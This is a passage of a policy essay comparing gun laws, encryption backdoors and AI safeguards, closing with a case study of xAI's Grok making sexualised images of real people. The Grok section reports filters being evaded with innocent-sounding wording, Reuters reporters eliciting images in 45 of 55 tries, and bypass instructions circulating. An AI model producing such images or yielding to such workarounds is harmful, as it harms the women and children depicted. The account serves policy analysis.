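| Background checks by dealers | Who can buy | Moderate | Fewer gun homicides |
| Gun bans for people under domestic-violence restraining orders | Who can own | Moderate | Fewer killings of partners |
| Waiting periods | When buyers get the gun | Moderate | Fewer gun suicides and fewer homicides |
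| Permits to purchase | Who can buy | Limited | Fewer homicides |
| Red-flag orders, which let courts remove guns from people at high risk | Who can own | Limited | Fewer suicides |
| Bans on high-capacity magazines | The product | Limited | Fewer or less deadly mass shootings |

Only the last row concerns the gun itself. The gun industry's trade body, NSSF (2020), read an earlier edition as showing no solid evidence for bans on certain rifles, magazine limits and several other measures. That was a fair description of the research, but it doesn't mean the measures fail. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* explains that studies have only 50 states to compare and that events such as mass shootings are rare, so even a useful law may have no detectable effect. Product laws face a further difficulty because they usually apply to new sales, and Americans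 already own an estimated 265 to 393 million guns, according to RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023). No state has tried replacing large calibres with small ones, so the most direct evidence for changing the product is still Braga and Cook's simulation.

The best-supported laws don't fit the user-blaming framing well either. Safe-storage laws and waiting periods apply to ordinary owners and buyers who have done nothing wrong. They keep a gun away from someone at a dangerous moment without anyone having to identify that person in advance. Background checks do sort good buyers from bad ones, and they seem to help, although Napoletano notes that the benefit shrinks when enforcement is poor or checks are easy to avoid. Bans on gun ownership by people under restraining orders also work better when the law makes them hand over the guns they already have. A chatbot company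 has much the same problem when it closes an account but lets the same person open another.

Gun laws may be more effective in combination than individually. In a separate RAND study that The Trace describes, states with the most restrictive laws had a 20% lower rate of gun deaths than states with the most permissive laws.

### The case for gun rights

Reason's *Gun Stats* (2012) argues that counting only the people guns kill leaves out anyone guns protect. It contrasts crimes committed with guns, which are easy to count, with crimes that guns prevent. This is a good argument, because any estimate of the harm guns add has to subtract the harm they prevent.

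How much harm guns prevent is very uncertain. *Defensive Gun Uses* gives a range from 108,000 defensive uses a year, based on the government's crime survey, to 2.5 million, based on smaller telephone surveys. Even the lowest figure is about 300 a day. According to The Trace (2022), RAND considered the highest figure "not plausible" but thought the government's was probably too low.

Small errors can greatly inflate the telephone surveys' estimates. Suppose one in 1,000 of 250 million adults, or 250,000 people, used a gun in self-defence last year. If just 1% of the others wrongly say they did, perhaps because they misremember the date, the survey's estimate will be about 2.75 million. This is another case of the base-rate problem. People may also call it self-defence when they draw a gun in a quarrel they helped to start. The researcher David Hemenway told The Trace that most defensive uses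 happen during arguments.

Gun-rights supporters also argue that restrictions fall on the wrong people. Platkin (2026), who sued several gun companies as New Jersey's attorney general, estimates in *Challenging Gun Industry Immunity* that about a thousand of the state's nine million people commit violent acts. A rule for every buyer therefore burdens many people who will never hurt anyone. NRA-ILA (1999), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association (NRA), argued that a ban on cheap handguns would take protection from poor people, the most frequent victims of violent crime.

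RAND's findings suggest that making carry permits easier to get increases violent crime, which is evidence against the claim that the public is safer when more people carry guns. They don't show that a particular person in a dangerous neighbourhood is worse off with a gun at home, and Napoletano lists defensive use among the major gaps in the research. Self-defence seems a serious reason not to remove guns from the public, but a much weaker reason to oppose waiting periods or a design that stops a pistol from firing automatically.

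### How blame affected the makers

In March 2000, facing lawsuits from many US cities, Smith & Wesson signed an agreement with the Clinton administration. It promised to supply locks with its handguns, to develop guns that only authorised users could fire, and to sell only through dealers who followed a code of conduct. In return, several governments agreed to drop their lawsuits or not to sue. The NRA accused the company of surrendering, many gun owners boycotted it, and no other large maker signed. Smith & Wesson's British owner, which had bought the company for about $112 million in 1987, sold it in 2001 for $15 million to a buyer that also took on debts. The Bush administration never enforced the agreement.

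Stability AI faced a milder version of this reaction when users objected to the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0. A company that adopts safeguards when its competitors don't may lose customers to them, even if it would gladly follow a rule that applied to everyone.

Congress blocked most lawsuits of this kind in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA). The Act is a liability shield, a law that protects a maker from lawsuits over harm others do with its product. Some people have proposed a liability shield for AI developers. The PLCAA still lets victims sue a seller who supplied a gun to someone the seller should have known was dangerous, or a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if this led to the harm. Victims can also sue over defects in design or manufacture, but if someone fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act, the law treats that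 act as the sole cause of the harm.

This legal rule blames the user more plainly than any AI company's terms of use. Under the exception for defects, a court can't consider whether a safer design would have saved a murder victim, as Haddon would have done. Gun makers therefore have little legal reason to design with criminal use in mind, though they still have to make sure that a gun doesn't go off when its owner drops it.

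The Act's exception for companies that break the law has allowed some large cases. Families of nine people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School accused the rifle maker Remington of violating Connecticut's consumer law in its advertising, and Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. Platkin argues that the industry persuaded people that the Act left them no way to sue.

Mexico was less successful when it sued Smith & Wesson and other companies, arguing that they had helped dealers sell guns illegally to traffickers who supplied Mexican cartels. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that PLCAA barred the lawsuit. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers took part in the illegal sales and wanted them to happen. It was not enough to allege that they knew some dealers were breaking the law and did too little to stop them.

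Lawsuits over Glock pistols concern the design more directly. A small illegal device called a switch lets many of the pistols fire automatically, at 800 or 900 rounds a minute according to Platkin. New Jersey alleges in its lawsuit that Glock has known about the problem since the 1980s and that it sells a version that can't be converted in another country. Chicago and Minnesota have also sued, and courts have refused to dismiss any of the three cases. Delaware filed its own suit in October 2026, according to Reynolds (2026), in *Jennings sues Glock gun manufacturer in first-of-its-kind automatic weapons case*.

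In October 2025 California's governor signed a law banning dealers from selling pistols that can easily be converted to automatic fire. The same month, Glock said it would discontinue many models and introduce a "V" series, which news reports described as harder to convert. Glock presented the change as a way to streamline its range. The timing suggests that legal pressure at least contributed. If so, blaming the tool led to a change in the product, which punishing people who used switches had not done.

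The California ban took effect on 1 July 2026. Rosales (2026), in *California Bans Glock-Style Handguns as DOJ Sues Over Switch Conversion Law*, reports that people can keep the pistols they own and still sell them to each other through a gun shop. Shops have to sell their remaining stock out of state. This limits what one state's ban can do, because people take guns across state lines. Platkin says over 80% of the guns used in crimes in New Jersey come from outside the state.

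Maryland, Connecticut and New York have passed similar laws, according to Post Journal's *Second amendment groups sue New York over 'Glock' handgun ban* (2026). All three states and California now face lawsuits. The US Justice Department sued California on the day its ban took effect, arguing that it violates the Second Amendment right to bear arms. Gun-rights groups sued New York. Glock itself has sued Maryland, according to Knighton's *Glock Sues Maryland Over Gun Ban* (2026).

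Glock argues that Connecticut's ban on pistols people can "readily" convert either should not cover its guns or is too vague (Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Ban On 'Convertible Pistols' Is Too Vague*). It also complains that officials gave no clear answer when it asked whether certain pistols break the law (Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Wouldn't Clarify Convertible Pistol Sale Ban*). The complaint is self-interested but reasonable, because a maker can't design to a standard that nobody will explain. A law requiring open-weight models to resist tampering would have the same problem unless it specified how much fine-tuning the safeguards had to withstand.

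### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A gun maker loses control of a gun after selling it, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can still intervene in every request. Those who blame the user argue that a maker can't know what its customers will do, and that argument is weaker for such a company. An open-weight model is more like a gun because its developer loses control of it on release, but anyone can copy the model almost for free, so controls on who first receives it are much less useful.

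Guns and AI systems also differ in purpose. A gun is useful for both defence and murder because it can wound, so a less deadly gun may also protect its owner less well. Many harmful AI capabilities are easier to separate from useful ones. For example, preventing an image editor from undressing people doesn't make it worse at removing a lamp post from a holiday photo. Computer security is an exception, and the gun-rights argument about defenders is strong there.

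Evidence on displacement is the easiest to misuse. Swiss men who didn't have an army gun at home during a suicidal crisis often didn't turn to another method, but a professional fraudster isn't in a passing crisis and has good reason to look for another chatbot. The Swiss result is probably a better guide to people who make an abusive image on impulse because the tool is at hand.

AI developers can also learn faster than gun researchers. States can't assign gun laws at random, and after nearly 30 years of studies most effects of those laws remain uncertain. A developer could apply a new safeguard to a random half of its accounts and compare abuse in the two halves within weeks. It would still have to check separately whether the blocked users had gone to another company. For the most dangerous capabilities, it shouldn't run such a test, because half the users would go without the safeguard.

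## Encryption: criminals, ordinary users and weakened products

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It is much harder to adjust than a gun, which a maker can make less deadly and a shop can refuse to sell to a violent customer. For more than 30 years, police have asked companies to build encrypted products that investigators can open. Most cryptographers reply that such products would be less safe for all their users.

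With end-to-end encryption, only the devices at each end of a conversation hold the keys needed to read it. In simplified form, each phone creates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The sender's phone scrambles a message with the recipient's public key, and only the recipient's secret key can unscramble it. The company carries text it can't read, so it has nothing useful to give the police or lose to a thief. To give the police access, the company would have to store copies of the secret keys, secretly add itself to the conversation, or make the phone copy messages before scrambling them. A bribed employee or a foreign spy who gained control of any of these methods could use it too. Good controls might keep such people out for years, but a single failure could expose millions of users.

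### Keys for the government

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt phone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each store half of a copy of it. Investigators with legal authority could collect both halves. Each call began with a 128-bit block that let them find and use the right key. The block held the chip's serial number, an encrypted copy of the key for that call, and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless the checksum was correct.

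In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the Clipper chip's checksum was too short. Its 16 bits allowed only 65,536 values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. This took about 42 minutes on average with Blaze's equipment, too slow for most phone calls but fast enough for files and email. The other chip would then accept the call, but the police would find a meaningless key in the block. A criminal could therefore have kept the strong encryption and blocked police access, while the government still held honest users' keys. A longer checksum would have fixed this flaw, but hardly anyone outside the government bought Clipper products, and the administration soon gave up on the chip.

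Blaze and 14 other computer scientists set out the general case against police access in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). Modern messaging apps regularly change their keys and delete the old ones, so someone who steals a key today can't read last year's messages. Police access would require companies to keep what they now delete. It would also add complicated code to every product, which tends to create new flaws, and whoever stored the keys would become a target for spies. The scientists also asked what a company should do if it built access for one government and a more repressive government then demanded the same.

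Such a failure had already happened in 2004 and 2005, when intruders at Vodafone Greece took over wiretapping functions in the company's exchanges and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024, US officials disclosed a much larger case, in which hackers linked to the Chinese state, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least nine telecoms companies. They stole call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that American investigators had requested under court orders. ACT, a trade group for app developers, cites the Salt Typhoon case in *Policymakers can protect children without breaking the internet* (2026) to warn the EU against restricting encryption.

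The Salt Typhoon breach is good evidence that spies want the data in wiretap systems, but weaker evidence that those systems caused the breach, because the hackers also controlled ordinary network equipment, from which they could reach unencrypted calls and texts. Afterwards, the US cybersecurity agency advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, which would have protected the content of their messages whether the hackers went through the wiretap systems or the network equipment.

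The size of the risk matters, but nobody knows it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company stores keys for 50 million accounts and has a 1% chance each year of having them all stolen. On average, that would expose 500,000 accounts a year. If the police use the keys to search 10,000 accounts a year, 50 accounts are exposed for each one searched. If the chance of theft were 0.01%, the police would search two accounts for each one exposed. Much of the disagreement between governments and cryptographers is about which estimate of the risk is closer to the truth, and experience with the Clipper chip and the phone networks supports the cryptographers.

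### What the police lose

The best-documented loss from encryption is in detecting images of child sexual abuse. Many companies scan unencrypted messages for known images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house to which OpenAI also reports. Europol, the EU's police agency, processed 1.1 million of these reports in 2025 for 24 countries, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. Britain's National Crime Agency has estimated that reports from technology companies contribute to about 800 arrests a month and help protect about 1,200 children.

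In December 2020, a change in EU privacy law led Facebook to stop scanning messages there, and NCMEC said that reports about the EU fell by 58% over the next 18 weeks. NCMEC's total count of reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Much of that fall came from grouping duplicates together, but the number of separate incidents also fell by about 7 million. Meta began encrypting Messenger end to end by default in December 2023, which probably explains part of that drop.

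A report is only a lead, and many are poor ones. German federal police received about 205,000 from NCMEC in 2024 and found nearly half of them irrelevant under criminal law. Meta said in 2021 that copies of six videos had made up more than half of the abuse material it reported over two months. Millions of lost reports therefore don't mean millions of undetected abusers. But some reports lead police to a child who is still being abused, and other evidence may not turn up in time. Opponents of police access sometimes write as if losing these reports would do almost no harm, which seems wrong.

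The British government argues that "a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home", and that the online world should be no different. The principle is reasonable, but police can search one house without changing the locks on every other house. They can similarly seize or hack one suspect's phone, though this takes more work per suspect. Encryption mainly deprives them of easy searches and of leads about people they had no reason to suspect.

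### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021 Apple announced a system that was meant to find known abuse images without letting the company look through everyone else's photos:

1. Before uploading a photo to Apple's iCloud storage, the phone would turn it into a short number, or hash. Resized copies of a picture would get the same hash.
2. The phone would compare the hash with a list of hashes from child-safety organisations. A cryptographic method would hide the result from both the phone and Apple.
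3. Apple would be able to decrypt the matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches.
4. Staff would check low-resolution copies and report any abuse material to NCMEC.

The threshold handles the base-rate problem well. Suppose each innocent photo has a one-in-a-million chance of matching the list. Someone who uploads 10,000 photos then has about a 1% chance of a single false match, but practically no chance of 30 unless the errors are related. Apple put the risk of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year.

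People also worried about deliberate misuse. Phone owners can't tell what pictures a list of hashes represents, so a government could try to add the hash of a protest banner. Apple promised to refuse such demands and to use only hashes supplied by organisations under at least two governments. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had also constructed different pictures with the same hash, which someone might use to incriminate an innocent person. Apple replied that a second check on its servers would catch these.

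After protests from researchers and civil-liberties groups, Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. It later said that scanning private data would give thieves new vulnerabilities to exploit and could lead to demands for much wider surveillance. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a group of security researchers had made a similar argument in 2021, calling such scanning bulk interception spread across every device.

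Apple kept another feature it had announced at the same time. This one blurs nude pictures on a child's phone and offers the child help, but reports nothing to Apple or the police, so a government would gain little by tampering with it. Scanning on the device is much less dangerous when only the phone's owner sees the result.

### Britain's order to Apple

The fear that a government might give Apple secret orders soon proved justified. In December 2022 Apple had introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to iCloud backups, photos and notes. By default Apple holds the keys to this data and can give the police a readable copy, but when the setting is on, the keys stay on the user's devices.

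In early 2025 the press reported that Britain had served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order to keep the ability to read such data. Apple withdrew the setting from British users that February. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports that this seems to have amounted to compliance, although the notice's terms are secret. Britain reportedly withdrew that notice and issued a second one. Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, writes that the second notice covers only British users. Apple has challenged the new demand.

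On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. It rejected the claim that admitting this would harm national security, but has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. The parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that new British users can't turn the setting on. People who already use it will have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but Apple has set no deadline.

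A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain an ability it has had for years. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats company-held keys as a catastrophe, because most iCloud users rely on them every day. But the requirement also prevents a company from making its product safer if the improvement would shut out the police. Criminals in Britain who know about the change can store their files elsewhere. The people most likely to lose protection are those who trusted Apple's settings and have never thought about keeping a backup elsewhere.

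### The EU proposal

In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search for child abuse material, even in encrypted chats. Since the companies can't read those chats, the search would have to happen on users' phones, much as Apple had planned. Member states' governments agreed in November 2025 to make scanning voluntary instead, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*, named after the critics' term for the law. By June 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the law.

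Temporary EU rules that let companies scan unencrypted messages to detect child abuse expired on 3 April 2026. The European Parliament had voted 311 to 228 against extending them, according to Daily Sabah's *EU lawmakers reject extension of child abuse detection rules* (2026). In *EU failure on temporary derogation puts children at risk* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them taken down, called the failure to agree a direct threat to child safety. In July, lawmakers restored the rules until April 2028, but encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

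The dispute over the permanent law resembles the choice between acting on users and changing the product. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) reports that governments want to allow companies to scan all users, while the Parliament wants to require them to scan suspects. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Parliament also insists that a judge approve each search. Searching only suspects protects more people's privacy, but it can't uncover an abuser nobody suspects.

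The error rate also depends on what companies search for. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) describes how software compares an image's hash with a database of verified abuse material. At least nine governments also want companies to look for new images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online intending to abuse them. No database can list these in advance, so a model has to classify each picture or conversation. It will make more mistakes than hash matching does, which makes the base-rate problem much worse.

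In a document that leaked on 1 December, the Irish government, which chairs the negotiations among member states, proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the German Bar Association fears this would allow companies to scan messages on phones before encryption. Scanning would remain voluntary for the companies, but users of an app that scans could avoid it only by leaving the app.

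Nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Breyer is a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law. The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the negotiators hope to finish on 8 December, though Reuter considers that far from certain.

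### Measures that leave encryption intact

Some useful measures avoid both punishing users in advance and weakening the product. In 2016 Facebook began letting recipients report an encrypted message and prove what it said. The sender's app uses a random key to compute a code from the message, then sends the code with the encrypted text. Facebook stamps the code without being able to read the message. If the recipient reports the message, their app sends Facebook the text, the random key and the stamped code. Facebook then checks that they match, which prevents recipients from inventing threats and senders from denying threats they made.

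The details of user reporting are hard to get right. In 2018 researchers showed that a sender could craft an abusive picture that would appear as a harmless one when the recipient reported it, and Facebook fixed the flaw. A bigger limitation is that reporting depends on someone wanting to report. Victims of threats, fraud or grooming might, but people trading images of child sexual abuse will not. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn surveyed online services for a 2022 study and found that they generally considered user reports the most useful way to detect abuse, except for images of child sexual abuse, where they preferred automatic scanning.

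WhatsApp found another way to reduce harm without reading messages. In 2018, after false rumours on the app had contributed to mob killings in India, it limited how many chats a user there could forward a message to at once. In January 2019 it set the limit at five chats for users worldwide. In April 2020 it lowered the limit to one chat at a time for messages that had already passed through a chain of at least five forwards. The app keeps the number of forwards inside the encrypted message, so WhatsApp's servers don't need to see it.

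The company said that the five-chat limit reduced forwarding by 25% and the later rule reduced the number of highly forwarded messages by 70%. It makes sense that long chains shrank most, because a small reduction at each step compounds. If everyone who receives a rumour passes it to two new people on average, the tenth round reaches 1,024 people, compared with about 58 if they pass it to 1.5.

These are WhatsApp's own figures, and they count messages rather than lies or killings. The limits also slow the spread of useful messages, such as recipes and flood warnings. Researchers in Brazil and the United States found in a 2019 simulation that forwarding limits could delay false content considerably but might not stop the most contagious items. Even so, few safeguards for encrypted products have a measured effect this large, and this one requires only a few extra taps from ordinary users.

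Police can also go after a product that mostly criminals use. EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging for about €1,500 every six months. In 2020, French and Dutch police got into its systems and installed software that copied messages from the phones, so they didn't have to break the encryption. By June 2023, Europol had counted 6,558 arrests worldwide and nearly €900 million in seized or frozen assets. Any honest customers lost their privacy too, and defendants in several countries challenged the evidence. But the operation didn't weaken the phones of the billions of people who used other services.

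### Why blaming the tool works worse than with guns

Encryption does add harm, because it lets some abusers escape whom the police would otherwise have caught. Lawmakers can reduce a gun's calibre, which Braga and Cook's results suggest would save lives, but they cannot weaken encryption for the police alone. If a county sheriff can read a message without the key, so can a foreign intelligence service.

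A background check for encryption would not help much either. A gun dealer can check buyers before handing over the gun, but anyone can copy encryption software, and the code for several good systems is public. Weakening one person's app also exposes everyone who writes to them. A blackmail victim, for example, may need to talk to a lawyer securely.

Free substitutes also matter, although not every criminal uses them. Martin recalls a 2018 essay in which technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew about police access. The millions of reports from Messenger support that argument, since many offenders kept using it when they could have moved to Signal for free. But EncroChat's customers paid thousands of euros a year to avoid ordinary phones. Police access would therefore probably catch careless offenders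 for a long time but hardly any organised ones, and everyone else would still be at risk.

Ordinary users also get more from encryption than most gun owners get from a gun. It protects them automatically from thieves, stalkers and spies, and unlike a gun, it doesn't make a suicidal owner more likely to die. The important exception is a child whom an adult grooms over an encrypted app, because encryption may leave that user worse off. User reports and warnings on the child's own phone help protect the child without anyone reading other people's messages.

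### AI capabilities that resemble encryption

Whether the same argument applies to an AI capability depends on whether a developer can withhold it from bad users, how easily those users can find a substitute, and whether ordinary users need it. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Capability | Can a developer withhold it from bad users alone? | Are substitutes easy to find? | Do many people need it? |
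|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end encryption | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writing business letters | Rarely, because a fraudulent letter can look the same as a real one | Yes | Yes |
| Finding software flaws | Partly, through vetted access | Increasingly | Yes, mostly through the people who repair software |
| Undressing people in photos | It has little reason to offer this to anyone | Yes, from open-weight models | No |
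| Making viruses more dangerous | Mostly, through vetted access | Much less so | No, apart from a few specialists |

Business writing is the AI use most like encryption. A developer that made its chatbot bad at writing letters would inconvenience millions of people, while the man with the bank notice could switch to another chatbot. Finding software flaws is the next closest, but a developer can limit this ability to vetted users unless it has released the model's parameters.

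Nudification resembles encryption only in that free substitutes exist. These limit how much one company can prevent, but they don't give it a reason to keep the feature, because hardly any honest user would miss it. Dangerous virology resembles encryption even less. A developer who uses the cryptographers' argument to defend either capability leaves out the part about ordinary users, which gives the argument most of its force.

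Most chatbots also differ from encrypted apps in that the company can read what users write, so it can monitor use and ban accounts. A developer could give up that access by running its chatbot so that even its staff couldn't see the conversations, and many users would welcome the privacy. The developer could still train the model to refuse, remove capabilities and run automatic filters inside the sealed system. But it couldn't notice that one account had written ten thousand bank notices unless it built a count into the system, as WhatsApp did with forwarded messages.

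## Grok's sexualised images, 2025 to 2026: one product and four kinds of safeguard

In December 2025, anyone with an account on the social network X could use Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of real people. Over the next three weeks, xAI and its sister company X Corp. threatened to punish users, limited the feature to paying users, and finally restricted what Grok would do.

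### From the edit button to the block

The fullest account of these decisions is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a report on whether the companies had broken the country's privacy law. From spring 2025, users could ask the @Grok account on X to alter a photo, and in July xAI gave it a model that kept people's faces more recognisable. On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. When someone asked @Grok for an edit in a public thread, it posted the result there, where everyone could see it, including the person in the photo.

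xAI had thought about misuse beforehand. Its privacy assessment noted that people could use Grok to make images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Besides relying on filters, the company limited how many requests people could send without logging in, so that abuse would more often come from an account it could ban. It rated the risk of occasional sexualised deepfakes as low and, according to the commissioner, did not consider that a large number of users might make them. This looks like the user-blaming framing at work. A company that expects a few bad actors will see being able to identify them as a sensible precaution, and has less reason to ask what a great many ordinary people will do with a new button.

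xAI says it began investigating on 28 December. The same day @Grok posted an apology for a sexualised image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) points out that a user had prompted Grok to write it, and that xAI itself said nothing for days. The only apology therefore came from a program that could not change its own filters.

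On 3 January X's safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X put the blame entirely on users and offered the usual safeguard of removing posts and suspending accounts.

By 9 January only paying subscribers could generate images through @Grok. According to Fortune (2026), the reasoning was that people with a credit card on file are, in theory, easier to identify if they misuse the feature. The restriction still treats the user as the problem, since anyone who pays can keep using the feature. But it also took the feature away from the great majority of users, which may have mattered more than the threat of identification.

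xAI made a less visible change at about the same time. It told the Canadian commissioner that on 8 January it had stopped @Grok from answering requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. On 14 January it extended the block to the Grok chatbot inside X and to the stand-alone app and website, for paying users too. X announced that day that it had "implemented technological measures" against editing real people into revealing clothing, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). The companies were now changing the tool. Part of the restriction applied only in places where such images are illegal, as PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* explains, so a woman's protection could depend on where the person editing her photo happened to be.

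### Tests after the block

Nine journalists tested the new restrictions for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded photos of themselves and invented stories in which the person shown had not consented or was especially vulnerable. In the first round, in mid-January, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, according to Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*. The public @Grok account had largely stopped producing them, but the chatbot still did. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused similar requests.

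The reporters were trying to make Grok fail, so 45 in 55 is not the failure rate for ordinary use. But they also made the test easier in one respect by telling Grok outright that the subject objected. xAI responded to Reuters with "Legacy Media Lies", according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

NBC News found more of these images on X in April 2026. xAI asked to review the findings, and most of the images were gone by the next day. X then said that it strictly prohibited users from undressing real people and that xAI had "extensive safeguards" against it. In June, WIRED went through hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of real women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger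 des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that the subjects included celebrities and an American elected official, and that instructions for getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. What users make with Grok is private by default, so dozens of public examples can't show whether the total was in the hundreds or the millions.

### How many images Grok made

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images it estimates Grok made on X from 29 December to 8 January. With the help of AI software, it classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised. That implies an estimated total of 3,002,712 sexualised images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

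If the sample was random, the sampling error is only about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images, either way. Misclassification could cause a larger error. If the software wrongly counted 5% of ordinary images as sexualised and missed none, the true total would be about 85,000 lower.

CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. This figure is much less certain, because it must be based on only about 100 images in the sample (23,000 ÷ 4.6 million × 20,000). Chance alone would give a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000, and even the lower number is horrifying for eleven days. It is also often hard to tell from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19, and judging 20 images differently would change the estimate by about 4,600.

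In a deliberately conservative count, The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, 41% of everything it posted. Neither figure is a count of victims, because one woman may appear in hundreds of pictures, and a picture doesn't show whether its subject is real or agreed to it.

CCDH's count starts the day after xAI says it began investigating and ends on the day of the first block, so the company already knew about the problem when Grok made all 3 million images. Grok made an average of about 270,000 a day. At that rate, a fully effective block on 1 January would have prevented around 1.9 million of them.

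### What each safeguard could have prevented

Nearly all of this harm was deliberate misuse, in that somebody asked for each picture. Some users no doubt thought of it as a joke, but the result was the same for the woman in the photo. Neither company has published how many people took part, which one would need to know to estimate what bans could have done. X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it suspended accounts for repeated or egregious violations and reported some to the police, but the commissioner's report gives no number.

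The number of users matters a great deal, as two invented cases show. In both, users would make 3 million images if X did nothing, and X either bans each user after their tenth image, with perfect detection and nobody returning, or blocks 80% of the images.

| | Prevented by bans | Prevented by the block |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 users make 300 images each | 2,900,000 (97%) | 2,400,000 (80%) |
| 1,000,000 users make 3 images each | 0 | 2,400,000 (80%) |

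The second case is probably closer to the truth, because an edit took only a photo and a few words and was free until 8 January. Real bans would also have done worse than these in the first case, because X would have had to find offenders among thousands of new images an hour. Software could have helped, but software that recognises abusive images well enough to justify a ban can also stop Grok from posting them.

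The 80% figure comes from the research group AI Forensics. More than half of the 20,000 Grok images it collected between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the share was close to 10%, a fall of about 80%. xAI introduced the block and the paywall on the same day, so nobody can say how much each contributed. X estimated that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" fell by about half, but the commissioner objected that X never gave the original total.

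In another mid-January analysis, AI Forensics found that an overwhelming majority of the user-generated Grok content it examined depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to Euronews. The two results are compatible if the second sample came from outside the public @Grok account, where Reuters also found the restrictions weakest. Some users may have moved from one part of Grok to another, which xAI could have prevented by restricting every part at once.

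Less of this activity probably moved to other companies' tools. The New York Times found that Grok's output over a few days exceeded the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites. Other tools already existed, so most people who used Grok this way had presumably not bothered with them. The comparison leaves out images that people make at home and never post, but it suggests that much of the harm from Grok's output would not have happened without Grok.

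A watermark would have done almost nothing on X. The @Grok account posted the images in the same thread as the users' requests, so readers could already see that a machine had made each picture and who had asked for it. A watermark might have helped later, for instance if a copy reached an employer who would otherwise take it for a real photo.

Removing the capability would have been the most reliable safeguard, but xAI had made that hard by giving its image generator a "spicy mode" for adult content in summer 2025. Developers can't filter nudity out of the training data, as they did for Stable Diffusion 2.0, if the model is supposed to produce sexual images, so the safeguards have to recognise when the person in a picture is real. The Canadian commissioner concluded that, with forethought, the companies could have offered a safer editor at comparable cost and with comparable benefits. That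 seems right, at least for a version that refused to undress anyone.

### The companies' defence

X and xAI say they never intended Grok to make such images. They told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that their rules already prohibited sexualising children and depicting people pornographically, and that they had filters on both requests and results. They said "adversarial users" got past these safeguards by choosing innocent-sounding words.

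Some users certainly did circumvent the safeguards. Filters that look for particular words are easy to get round, and once a phrase works in a public thread, thousands of people can copy it. Developers therefore need to plan for circumvention, and the companies' filters on results should still have caught the pictures. Circumvention also doesn't explain what happened in Reuters' test, in which the reporters did not disguise the lack of consent.

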